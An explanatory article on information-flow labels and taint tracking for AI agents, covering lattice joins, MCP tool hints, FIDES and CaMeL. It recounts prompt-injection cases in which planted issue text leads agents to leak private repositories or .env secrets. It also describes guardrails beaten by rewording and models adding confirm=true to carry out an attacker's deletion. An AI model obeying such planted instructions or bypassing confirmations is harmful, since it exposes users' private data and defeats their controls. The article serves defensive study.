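# Inferred and self-asserted data sensitivity labels in AI agent systems

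## Sensitivity labels and taint tracking in brief

A sensitivity label is a tag on a piece of data that records who may see it, either as a level (public, private) or as a set of permitted readers. Taint tracking means following labelled data through a computation and marking whatever it influences, so that a summary of a private file is also labelled private. Both ideas date from computer security research of the 1960s and 1970s, much of it for military systems. Engineers have recently applied them to AI agents, which read from many places, write to many others, and pass everything through a language model.

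An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model proposes a tool call, such as opening a file, searching a mailbox or posting a comment. Software called the runtime carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then proposes another call. A source is a place where data enters this loop. A sink is a tool call that sends data out or has some other effect. Many tools are both. For example, a web search brings in pages and sends the query to someone else's server.

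### A leak made of permitted steps

Suppose a programmer has two repositories (project folders with their history) on the code-hosting site GitHub, one public and one private. Anyone on the internet can file an issue, meaning a bug report or a request, against the public one. The programmer asks a coding agent to look through the open issues. One of them, written by a stranger, contains instructions for the agent to collect information from the programmer's other repositories and add it to the public project. The agent reads the issue, reads the private repository, and publicly posts what it found.

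The security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated this in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), using Claude 4 Opus and repositories set up for the test. The agent opened a pull request (a proposed code change) on a public repository for a Pacman game that exposed details of the user's private repositories, planned move to South America and salary. The attack used prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a model will read as data. It did not require a flaw in the tools, and Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the vulnerability by patching its server.

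The same pattern appeared a year later in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a service that runs agents automatically when something happens in a repository. In July 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Noma Labs had filed an issue disguised as a request from a sales executive, and that the agent had fetched README files from a public and a private repository and posted them in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this kind of attack, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*, but Noma's researchers varied the wording until the word "additionally" got past them.

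An ordinary permission check would allow each of these steps, because it only tests whether a given user may perform a given action on a given object. Anyone may read a public issue, and the agent acts for the owner, who may read the private repository and post to the public project. The private read and the public post would each be harmless without the other. The post is a leak because part of its text came from the private repository, and a check that examines one call at a time has no record of that.

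Human approval offers limited protection. Claude Desktop, the application in Invariant Labs' test, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking them. The first two requests in the test would have looked routine to anyone, though a careful user might have spotted the salary in the final one.

### Sensitivity, integrity and taint

To catch the leak, the runtime tracks where data has been using labels, usually two. The sensitivity label, which many security papers call confidentiality, records who may see the data. The integrity label records whether the data comes from a trusted party. In the repository case, the issue is labeled public and untrusted, while the private files are labeled private and trusted.

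Data is tainted by a source if that source may have influenced it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for recording what agents do, distinguishes influence from evidence, since a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. Taint tracking covers only influence. If a model reads a salary figure and apparently ignores it, the model's output is still tainted, because nobody can reliably establish that the model ignored the figure. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, lists disentangling inputs inside a model as an open research challenge.

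A cautious runtime therefore treats anything the model writes as possibly dependent on anything it has read, so the runtime needs a rule for combining labels.

### The lattice and the join

Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gave that rule its standard form. Her model has a set of security classes (called labels here), a relation that specifies which classes may flow into which, and an operator that determines the class of a result from the classes of its inputs. She argued that the relation must be a partial order. Data may always flow to its own class. Two different classes may not flow into each other, since one of them would then be redundant. If data may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may also flow from A to C, because a program could otherwise get around a ban on that flow by copying the data through B.

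With a few further assumptions (a finite set of classes, a lowest class), the structure is a lattice, so any two labels have exactly one join. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each label being combined. It must be at least as restrictive as each of them to prevent leaks, and it must be the least restrictive such label because a runtime that labeled everything top secret would never leak data but would be unusable.

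For levels, the join is the higher one. A system with two levels, public and private, has little to compute: public with public stays public, and anything combined with private becomes private. The classic military scale has four levels: unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret. A report that draws on a confidential file and a secret one is secret:

join(confidential, secret) = secret

Reader sets need a different calculation, because a shorter list is a more restrictive label. Only people who could read every input may read the result, so the join is the intersection:

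join({Alex, Priya}, {Alex, Marco}) = {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The names in this example, which involves no attacker, come from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, which describes prototypes that add labels to working agents. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the numbers yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both messages, anything it writes carries the label {Alex}, and the runtime will not let it reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in, the join of the two messages' labels would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have sent the reply.

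Neither of those two reader sets is stricter than the other, so the theory needs a lattice rather than a single ranking of levels. Denning's example of labels as sets uses categories of content (medical, financial, criminal). Those sets combine by union, because a file that mixes medical and financial records belongs to both categories. Reader sets must combine by intersection instead, because taking their union makes the system more permissive with every document the agent opens.

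Integrity labels also combine conservatively. A result that draws on both trusted and untrusted data is treated as untrusted, because the untrusted data may have influenced it.

### No write-down

A label has an effect only when something checks it at a sink. The oldest rule for that check, which security engineers call "no write down", is that a program that can read data at one level must not write to anything at a lower level. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a US defence research contractor, developed the rule for the Air Force in a series of reports that began with *Secure Computer Systems* (1973).

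On the two-level scale, an agent that has read private data may write only to private places, and an agent that has read only public data may write to either. On the four-level scale, a program that has read a secret file may write to secret and top secret files but not to confidential or unclassified ones. Writing upward is allowed because the rule protects only secrecy and does not prevent a low-level program from corrupting a top secret file. Bell (1974) refined the rule in the third volume of *Secure Computer Systems* by giving each program a "current" security level. A program reads at or below its current level, appends to files at or above it, and has full write access only at that level.

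The level can be fixed in advance, like a person's clearance, or it can rise as the program reads. Denning describes two early systems in which it rises. ADEPT-50 gave each process the join of the classes of all the files it had opened, and Rotenberg's Privacy Restriction Processor used the join of the classes of everything the process had read. Agent designers use a similar level, called a context label, which is the join of the labels of everything the model has read so far in a run. GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, has an experimental context label, enabled by a switch named after FIDES, an information-flow system for agents.

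Applied to the repository case, the context label gives the result that the permission check could not:

| Step | Permission check | Label check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the public issue | Passes: anyone may read it | Context becomes public, untrusted |
| Agent reads the private repository | Passes: the owner may read it | Context becomes private, untrusted |
| Agent tries to post in the public repository | Passes: the owner may post there | Blocked: private, untrusted context and a public sink |

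The second row joins both labels. The private files are trusted, but the context already held the stranger's text, so the context stays untrusted while its sensitivity rises to private. Microsoft blocks a public post when the context has this combination of labels. An agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, never reaches this combination and can finish without interruption. The outcome does not depend on whether the model recognises the attack or how the stranger phrased it.

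ADEPT-50 showed that a system must check sensitivity labels when data is written, as well as keep track of them. Going by the system's published description, Denning noted that a process with top secret clearance could write anything it had previously read into an existing file of a lower class. ADEPT-50 computed the process's label but did not check it before allowing that write.

The mathematics behind sensitivity labels and taint tracking is half a century old and undisputed, but its use in agents is much newer. Wang and colleagues review 71 works, of which 17 are unrefereed preprints. These are concentrated in runtime enforcement, information-flow auditing and the monitoring of agent runs, so results from those areas warrant some caution.

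### Two ways to learn a label

The table takes for granted that the issue and the private files came with correct labels. A runtime has two ways of getting them.

An agent system can accept a self-asserted label, which is one declared by the tool, server, agent or author that supplies the data. Microsoft and GitHub built an example for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface through which agents find and call tools on servers. GitHub's MCP server can now label each result, marking files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. GitHub is well placed to do this because it holds the visibility setting of every repository. The integrity label, trusted or untrusted, is less reliable because a private repository can easily contain text that somebody pasted from a stranger's email, and that text would still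 be labeled "trusted".

The runtime can also work the label out for itself. An inferred label is the join of the labels of everything the data may derive from. If a tool takes a private file and a public template and returns a document, the runtime infers that the document is private, whatever the tool declares about it. For tools that supply no labels, Microsoft suggests assuming that every argument of a call may flow into its result. Inference has to start somewhere, though. A join only combines labels that already exist, so the first label on data from a new source comes from an administrator's settings, from a cautious default, or from an assertion after all. (Some defaults lean on tool annotations, which are hints about a tool's behaviour that an MCP server declares about itself.)

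An inferred label can be stricter or looser than the declared one. Suppose an agent sends a private customer file to a tool that counts rows, and the tool returns the number 412 labeled "public". The inferred label is "private", because the number derives from a private file. The declared label may be right, since a bare count is often harmless, but it may also be a programmer's oversight or a deliberate attempt to leak the data. Now suppose the agent sends a public company name to a personnel database and gets back a record labeled "private". Inference from the arguments alone gives "public", but the declared label is clearly better here, because the database added data that the runtime had never seen. The runtime has a record of what went into a call, but only the server's operator is in a position to know what the server added.

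The runtime combines the asserted and inferred labels into an effective label, which the policy check uses. The central problem in designing such a system is how to set the effective label when the two differ. Accepting an asserted label that is too low leaks data, which is a worse error than blocking harmless work by overruling a low label that was correct.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* places labels, and the machinery that carries and enforces them, in the trusted computing base, the part of a system that must work correctly for any security guarantee to hold. It generally leaves tools and their outputs outside. A runtime that lowers a label because a tool declared a lower one in effect adds that tool to the trusted computing base.

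### Terms for labels that rise, leak or fall

Label creep is the steady rise of labels under repeated joins, until the runtime blocks harmless actions. An implicit flow is information conveyed by which action an agent takes or omits, without copying the data, as when an agent posts "done" in public only if a private file mentions a certain client. Laundering is the accidental or deliberate loss of a sensitive label as data passes through steps that each look low in sensitivity. Declassification is the deliberate, authorised lowering of a sensitivity label. The military model had a forerunner of it, in which Bell exempted certain trustworthy programs from the no-write-down check once someone had shown that they would not leak.

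## Labelling data where it enters the agent

Every taint tracker depends on the labels its sources first receive. If a salary file enters the agent labelled "public", every summary, query and email derived from it will be labelled public too, even though the runtime follows its rules correctly. The first label can come from the tool's author, the document's owner, the access settings of the system that stores the document, a content classifier, or the language model itself.

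A tool's developer knows which files or services the code reads and where it sends its arguments. For that reason, *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis from Brown University, calls the developer "ideally placed" to supply labels. But the developer of a general file-reading tool can't know whether a particular company keeps recipes or payroll in the folder. Even an honest developer benefits slightly from understating sensitivity, because a tool that looks harmless triggers fewer prompts, and a dishonest one can do so to obtain the data.

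The document's owner knows things that aren't in the text, for example that the sales figures are secret until Thursday. A lower label makes a document easier to share, so owners have a mild reason to understate its sensitivity too. More often, they probably never set a label, or leave one in place after the reason for it has gone.

An access-control list is the storage system's record of who may open an item. The organisation already depends on this list to keep people out, and a stranger can't change it by writing text for the agent to read. Its errors come from the people who maintain it. For example, if somebody shared a folder with the whole company to save time, everything in the folder gets a company-wide label.

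A content classifier assigns a label from the text alone, for example by looking for card numbers. It is useful when the text has no owner or access list to consult, as when a user pastes it into a chat. But it may not distinguish a table of next quarter's sales, which is secret, from a table of last year's, which is not, because the two look much alike. An attacker who controls the wording can also keep changing it until the text passes, as Noma's researchers did with GitHub's guardrails.

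The model has more information, since it has read the whole conversation, but the text it would have to judge may contain an attacker's instructions. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to such instructions, though for deletions rather than labels. The test server deleted a note only if the call included the setting confirm=true, which the tool's schema and refusal message both named. Text planted in a list of notes told the model to delete a second note. When the planted text did not mention the setting, four low-cost models attempted the deletion 169 times and added confirm=true themselves in 127 of those attempts. A model that readily confirms an attacker's deletion is a poor judge of whether a file is public. Microsoft's design therefore relies on labels that an attacker can't manipulate and keeps the policy check independent of the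 model's judgement.

### What MCP tools declare about themselves

MCP gives tool authors a standard place to make assertions. Besides a display name, an author can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool:

| Hint | What "true" means | Value assumed if absent |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy things as well as add them | true |
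| idempotentHint | Repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | false |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties | true |

By default, a client should assume that a tool without annotations may change or destroy things and reach the outside world. None of the hints covers whether the tool reads private data. A tool that returns the payroll and one that returns the office's opening hours can both be accurately annotated as read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and closed-world.

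openWorldHint is the closest thing to a label, and it mainly concerns integrity. In a March 2026 blog post reviewing the hints, the Model Context Protocol project advises clients to treat anything that counts as external for a tool as a possible source of untrusted content. "External" may mean outside the corporate network or outside the local machine, depending on where the server runs, so two honest authors can set the hint differently for the same kind of tool.

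The post also recounts a dispute that began with the original proposal. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer went further, arguing that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display name. As a compromise, MCP's maintainers called all the properties hints, required clients to treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted, and left each client to decide how much weight to give them. The documentation for the protocol's Java library, Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, says more bluntly that clients should never base tool-use decisions on annotations from untrusted servers.

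The compromise depends on which servers count as trusted. According to the March 2026 post, most clients in practice trust every server that is installed. A server also keeps that trust when it changes. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that the protocol gives clients no built-in way to check whether a tool's definition or behaviour has changed since approval. It recommends storing a hash (a short fingerprint) of each approved definition. That would catch a changed annotation, but not a change the operator makes to the code behind the definition.

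The post proposes judging new annotations by whether each is a hint or a contract. A hint informs a decision and remains useful even if some servers get it wrong. An annotation that is useful only when true is a contract, and the post would put it in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime. By this test, a sensitivity label is a contract whenever the runtime relies on it to let data out, because sensitive data falsely labelled "public" would leak. The same label could still serve as a hint in a display, or as one input to a policy engine that checks it against other signals.

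Later versions of the specification have left the gap open. The four hints date from March 2025. The Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog for November 2025 covers changes to authorization, icons and tool names, among others, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog for July 2026 lists no change to tool annotations. The July revision adds a field called cacheScope, with the values "public" and "private", which only controls whether shared intermediaries may cache a response. A builder could easily mistake it for a sensitivity label. Servers must include the field with lists of tools and with the resources they offer for reading, but need not include it with the results of tool calls.

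An interest group is considering what to add to the protocol. The Model Context Protocol project published the group's charter in April 2026. The charter leaves open whether tool responses, as well as tool definitions, should carry annotations, and it puts SEP-1913, a draft on trust and sensitivity annotations, on the agenda. A labelling scheme could also develop outside the core specification, because the July revision created a formal process for extensions. Extensions have their own maintainers and version numbers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Microsoft and GitHub currently put their labels in a general metadata field. Clients that don't recognise the labels can still use the server, but the labels don't protect them.

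### How often the hints are true

Researchers have measured how often authors set the hints much better than how often the hints match a tool's behaviour. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 locally installed servers at random from the official registry and tried to start each one once. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, 58.8% of which had no annotations. Of the 194 servers with any tools, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had them on none. In a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, only 41.5% of tools lacked annotations, so a builder who looks only at well-known servers will underestimate how often annotations are missing.

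Hints look more common on remote servers, partly because one publisher sets all four on every tool. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the declarations of 98,291 tools on remote servers and found at least one hint on 74.0% of them. That publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools, and without it the share with hints fell to 52.8%. The most common combination of values covered 39.9% of tools with the publisher included and 7.3% without it. Many of these hints therefore come from a template, and their presence is weak evidence that anyone considered the individual tool. Trofimov and Novikov called none of the tools, so they couldn't check whether the hints were true.

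Yao and colleagues come closest to an accuracy figure, which they derived by reading source code. They sampled 1,000 server repositories, had two language models classify 366 tools, and counted 269 as destructive, meaning that a call could irreversibly delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They paired these tools with 41 open-source agent applications and libraries, and assumed that each application or library would ask the user before every call unless an annotation marked the tool read-only or non-destructive. In 5.4% of the pairings, a destructive call would run without approval because the tool had one of these annotations and its server did not ask for approval either. Including the destructive tools that their automated search had missed raised the figure to at least 10.6%.

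That suggests that roughly one destructive tool in ten carries a false assurance, though the estimate is quite uncertain. The correction is so large because the automated search missed 83% of the destructive tools in the 40 repositories that Yao and colleagues examined in full. The classification also depends partly on judgement. In 5 of the 56 cases where human checkers were sure of their answer, they considered an action reversible or harmless when the models had classified it as destructive.

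Authors may also have little reason to be careful. In 39 of the 41 applications and libraries, setting destructiveHint did not change whether the user was asked, so a mistake in it would have gone unnoticed there.

These studies include no comparable figure for sensitivity because the standard hints have no field for declaring data "public". The studies could therefore not check such a label against code that returns salaries, in the way they could check "non-destructive" against code that deletes files.

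### Labels from access settings

Since the standard hints can't express how sensitive data is, Microsoft's prototypes determine sensitivity mostly from settings that already control human access, such as the visibility of a GitHub repository. The label has to be attached to each result rather than to the tool, because the same tool can read a public file on one call and a private file on the next.

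Ntousakis ran into this problem with SAMOS, a gateway between agents and MCP servers that enforces labels attached to whole tools. A developer or administrator rates each tool's "read confidentiality" and "write confidentiality" as high or low. A fixed label works for a tool that reads only the payroll, but GitHub's get_file_contents reads whatever repository it is pointed at. Ntousakis offers two remedies. The tool can return a classification with each result, as GitHub's server now does, or the developer can split get_file_contents into get_public_file and get_private_file. Splitting lets an administrator forbid private reads in advance, but the model then has to pick the right tool, and get_public_file has to refuse private repositories or its fixed label will be wrong. All of SAMOS relies on the tools behaving correctly.

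Repository visibility is a coarse label even when it is accurate. Suppose Alex and Priya can read one private repository, and Alex and Marco can read another. With levels, both repositories are "private", so an agent that has read the first may write to the second, where Marco will see the result. Reader sets would catch this:

readers of the data = {Alex, Priya}

readers of the destination = {Alex, Marco}

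people who would gain access = {Alex, Marco} − {Alex, Priya} = {Marco}

Reader sets for email take almost no work to determine, as with Priya's and Marco's messages, because the people on a message are the people who may read it. But a mailing list is one address that stands for many people, so the runtime has to expand it before it can compare the set with anything.

The destination's readers can come from an access list too. In an example for Microsoft Teams, the policy fetches the channel's current members just before a message is sent and subtracts the permitted readers, as in the calculation above. If the context is untrusted and anyone is left over, the runtime prompts the user with a list of the people who would gain access. Both sets use the same user IDs here, but a builder who combines several services would have to match their accounts first, because the same person may appear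 as an email address in one and a username in another.

### Inferring annotations from code and behaviour

If a tool has no useful access list behind it, someone has to write its labels, and Ntousakis expects hand annotation to scale badly and produce inconsistent results. IBM Research has presented a method for inferring the annotations for MCP-based agents. It first uses static analysis, examining the agent's source code and libraries without running them, to find out what the software can do and how it handles data. It then adds information from the deployment configuration. Finally, it runs the software in a monitored environment and watches network traffic and the file system to catch interactions that the code analysis missed and to check the inferred annotations.

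IBM reports in its abstract that combining the steps improves accuracy, but gives no figures. Work by other groups explains why one step would not be enough. According to *Unsafe by Flow* (2026), static analysers have trouble finding where an MCP tool begins because developers register tools in many different ways. The paper also notes that conventional analysers follow what the client sent in, while the data to be tracked often arrives from outside, for example in the body of a web response. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), static analysis missed all seven JavaScript servers in a test collection of vulnerable servers, while running them in a sandbox exposed all seven. However, running a tool reveals only the behaviour that the test triggers.

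*My Credentials, Please* (2026) addresses part of that weakness by testing tools with arguments an attacker would choose. Its system, MCP-FSD, infers which files a tool should access, then checks whether those arguments make the tool return planted fake credentials from outside that scope. Such a test could show that a tool labelled as reading one project folder can also read the user's keys.

Even a tool's description can help in labelling the data the tool brings in. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) predicts from descriptions alone where a tool gets outside data, and human evaluators who read the source code found the predictions correct for 93.7% of tools. Predicting what the tool does with the data was harder. Of 38 predicted flows that the evaluators found implausible or only partly plausible, 24 involved tools that reduced the outside content to identifiers, counts or status codes.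 Labels based on such predictions would tend to be too cautious, although even a count can disclose sensitive information.

Tool descriptions can also be wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that clients check that each tool's description matches its code before making the tool available to a model, and restrict outgoing traffic where sensitive data is involved.

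All these methods are better at finding capabilities than at finding sensitivity. Code analysis can establish that a tool reads a folder and opens a network connection, but not that the folder holds personnel files. The deployment configuration can show which folder or account an administrator connected, but the administrator still has to make the first judgement about whether its contents are private. These methods do save labour and catch false declarations about what a tool does.

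### When nobody supplies a label

Many tools will have no label, so a runtime needs a default for their results. It can assume that every argument may flow into the result, but this covers only the data the agent sends to the tool. For data the tool adds, Microsoft suggests treating results from open-world tools as untrusted and results from tools that require authentication as private.

Authentication is only a rough guide to privacy, and it can make labels too strict or too lax. If an agent logs in to GitHub and reads a public issue, the result is marked private, which could needlessly stop the agent from replying in public. A tool that reads files on the user's own computer may require no login, and under these assumptions its results are marked private only if its arguments were. The argument is usually just a file path, so a file of passwords could be labelled "public".

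Microsoft Agent Framework, a software library for building agents, has a simpler default. Its experimental security module treats unlabelled tool output as untrusted and public. Untrusted is the more restrictive integrity value, but public is the least restrictive of the framework's three sensitivity levels (the others are private and user identity). Sensitive output from a tool the developer forgot to annotate is therefore handled as public. Microsoft describes the default as secure and says in its documentation that such a tool "fails closed rather than open", which is true only of integrity.

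The documentation's own example shows the consequence with one change. An agent sorts incoming issues for a software project. It can read issues, read files and post public comments, and the comment tool accepts nothing more sensitive than "public". A stranger's issue contains instructions to read a file called .env, which holds secrets, and to post its contents. In Microsoft's version the developer has labelled file contents "private". Suppose the developer forgets:

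| Step | Context if file contents have a "private" label | Context if they have no label |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the issue | untrusted, public | untrusted, public |
| Agent reads .env | untrusted, private | untrusted, public |
| Agent tries to post the secrets | Blocked: private exceeds the public limit | Allowed: public is within the limit |

The outcome is the same if the framework instead gives the unlabelled result the joined labels of the call's inputs, because the only input is a file name. The "untrusted" label doesn't prevent the post either. The developer could forbid comments from an untrusted context, but then the agent couldn't do its job of replying to strangers' issues after reading them.

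Microsoft's walkthrough, like this one, turns off a default feature that hides untrusted results from the main model. With the feature on, the planted instructions would not reach that model directly, and the attack would be harder. But the contents of .env would still have the wrong sensitivity label, so the check on public comments would not stop them if they reached it by another route.

The permissive default has a practical advantage. If unlabelled results were private, an agent that looked up the weather with an unlabelled tool could post nothing in public for the rest of the run. A developer can still change the default to "private" and mark harmless tools as public one by one. Mistakes then show up as blocked calls, which users will complain about. With the default at "public", a missing label blocks nothing, so even the framework's trial mode, which shows developers which calls a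 policy would have stopped, would not reveal the omission.

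## Carrying labels through the model, tools and memory

A correct first label protects data only if it is still attached when the data reaches a sink. In an ordinary program, a taint tracker can carry labels forward line by line. If the program computes c = a + b, then c depends on a and b, and the tracker can ignore a salary stored in d. Line-by-line tracking doesn't work inside a language model, because any input token (a word or part of a word) may influence any output token. Searching the output for copied text can miss a paraphrase of a private memo, because the two may share almost no wording.

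The sound default is to label every output with the join of the labels on everything the model has read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach in FIDES, a Microsoft research system that tracks sensitivity and integrity labels through an agent. The paper mentions a more permissive method, which finds the messages that influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from only those messages, but leaves it out for simplicity.

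### The context-label rule

The runtime updates the context label each time the model reads something:

new context label = join(old context label, label of the new message)

In FIDES, a run normally starts with the label "trusted, public", the default for the system prompt and the user's request. That default is wrong if the user pastes a salary into the request, so the runtime has to allow a stricter starting label.

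Whatever the model writes next carries the context label, including its choice of tool and every argument it fills in. A second rule labels what the tool returns:

label of the result = join(label of the call, labels of the arguments, labels of the stored data the tool may read)

The last term covers data the tool adds from a file or database. If the tool can also write to storage, the runtime gives the same label to everything the tool may have changed. Suppose an agent reads private mail and saves notes to a file. The runtime labels the file private, and the notes keep that label when the agent opens them later.

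The rule is safe because it covers everything a tool may read, but this can also make labels stricter than necessary. A tool that queries one table has a short list of things it may read. A shell command can open almost any file on the machine, so a complete list for it covers nearly the whole disk, and a runtime that follows the rule literally would label every result as strictly as the most sensitive file there.

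### The mail example, step by step

Microsoft's example of Alex's mailbox shows how the context label changes with each message. In the example, Marco asks about sales figures that Priya has sent to Alex. Public data has "everyone" as its reader set, so the context starts with that set. The last column shows the same example, except that Priya copies Marco in on her message.

| Step | Context label if Priya wrote only to Alex | Context label if Priya copied Marco in |
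|---|---|---|
| Run starts | everyone | everyone |
| Agent reads Priya's message | {Alex, Priya} | {Alex, Priya, Marco} |
| Agent reads Marco's message | {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex} | {Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco} |
| Agent tries to send Marco a summary | Stopped: Marco is not in {Alex} | Allowed: Marco is in {Alex, Marco} |

The check ignores what the reply contains. If Priya had written only to Alex, the runtime would block even "Sorry, I can't share those yet", because the model had read the sales figures before writing it. If the agent had answered Marco before opening Priya's message, the context label would have been {Alex, Marco} and the reply would have gone out. In both columns, the agent can no longer write to Priya, because Marco's question went only to Alex. These restrictions accumulate over a long run, which is known as label creep.

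### One label per run, per variable or per value

The simplest design keeps a single context label for the whole run. GitHub's Copilot CLI does this when a user turns on its experimental flag. According to Microsoft, the program updates the label after every tool result and attaches it to every tool call. The runtime has very little to store, and the model sees all its data as usual. But the feature doesn't yet cover every tool, and the only MCP server it covers is GitHub's.

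FIDES adds a label for each variable. When a tool returns something whose label would raise the context label, FIDES puts the value in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. It does this field by field, so the model might see an email's date but only a name such as #read_emails_0.body in place of its text. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents.

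If the task requires reading the text, the planning model can send the variable and a question to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. Simon Willison described this arrangement in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. The quarantined model's answer goes into a new variable, labelled with the join of the context label and the labels of all the variables used. The planning model can also request a variable's contents directly, and the context label then rises as it would have if the contents had not been hidden.

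FIDES can restrict the form of the quarantined model's answer. Suppose a user wants the agent to create a calendar event if any recent email requests a meeting. The quarantined model answers only yes or no. The planning model reads the answer and, if it is yes, requests the meeting's details in a second variable, which it passes to the calendar tool without reading them. The yes-or-no answer still comes from untrusted email, but FIDES records its type beside its label, and a policy may accept it because one bit leaves an attacker little room for instructions.

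CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, labels every value in a program. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how it works. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in restricted Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. A quarantined model without tools extracts structured information from text when the program calls it. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a Python function that checks the arguments and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny".

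Applied to Alex's mailbox, the three designs differ most when the agent only needs to acknowledge Marco's message:

| Design | What carries a label | What the planning model reads | Acknowledgement to Marco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI's context label | The run as a whole | Every tool result | Stopped once the agent has read Priya's message |
| FIDES | The context and each hidden variable | Results that don't raise the context label, and names for the rest | Allowed if the quarantined model drafts it from Marco's message alone |
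| CaMeL | Each value in the program | The user's request, but no tool results | Allowed if the program drafts it from Marco's message alone |

The last two rows treat the labels as reader sets and assume that the planning model never reads Priya's text. FIDES lets the model choose its next step after each result, whereas CaMeL's privileged model writes the whole program before any data arrives. The program can branch on the data, but only into branches the model wrote in advance. If an email says "please do whatever the attached checklist requires", no program written beforehand can contain the right calls.

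### What taint tracking can guarantee

Costa and colleagues prove their guarantee for a simplified agent. In their model, a planner is a function that takes its current state and the latest message and returns a new state and an action. The action is to query the language model, call a tool, or finish. Tools read and write a shared data store in which every item is public or secret. The runtime checks a policy before each tool call and refuses the call if the check fails.

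The paper describes two basic policies. One allows a consequential call, such as a bank transfer, only if the call and its arguments are trusted. The other allows a call to send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the data. Used alone, the second policy doesn't stop a stranger's instructions from steering the agent, but it limits the damage because the agent still can't send data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

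The property that this setup can enforce for sensitivity is explicit secrecy. Take two stores, d₁ and d₂, that agree on all public items but may differ in their secrets. Let g be the combined effect on the store of the steps the agent has taken. Explicit secrecy requires that:

if d₁ and d₂ agree on public items, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) agree on public items

For a fixed sequence of steps, changing the secrets can't change what ends up in public places. The proof assumes a deterministic model. Taint tracking can also enforce integrity rules and, with a record of past calls, rules about their order.

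The words "for a fixed sequence of steps" exclude implicit flows. Suppose an agent refreshes a public status page only if a private file names a certain client, and the refresh tool takes no arguments. Explicit secrecy holds because the refresh has the same effect whatever the file contains. The timing of the refresh still reveals the client, and a policy that checks arguments can't prevent this because the tool has none.

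A stronger property called non-interference would rule that out, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would essentially forbid an agent that had read anything secret from calling any tool that might write somewhere public. They settle for explicit secrecy, as earlier systems for phones and web browsers did. Their model also excludes leaks through timing or network packet size.

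Labels also do not ensure that the content is accurate. An email can contain an instruction that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary, and FIDES will deliver that summary with the correct "untrusted" label. A policy can block all untrusted text, but the agent then finishes considerably fewer tasks.

### FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals. They paired each user task with every attack goal in the same environment, planted instructions written by an attacker who knows the available tools, and ran everything five times.

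AgentDojo has no labels, so they had to be added for the evaluation. For confidentiality, an email's permitted readers were its sender and recipients. For integrity, a field was marked untrusted everywhere if any attack in the benchmark used it. This gives a clean baseline, but the labels were right about every attack by construction. A deployed system would have to get its labels from tool authors, owners and administrators, who can make mistakes.

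With GPT-4o, a basic agent with no policy checks fell to 152 attacks, after the researchers removed cases that AgentDojo had miscounted. FIDES without policy checks fell to 21. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against FIDES, and none succeeded against the basic agent either. The checks on a plain context label were therefore enough for security on this benchmark. The hidden variables earn their place by letting the agent finish more work under those checks:

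| Percentage of tasks completed, no attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84 |
| GPT-4o, basic agent, checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 42 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50 |
| o1, basic agent, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84 |
| o1, basic agent, checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44 |
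| o1, FIDES, checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 61 |

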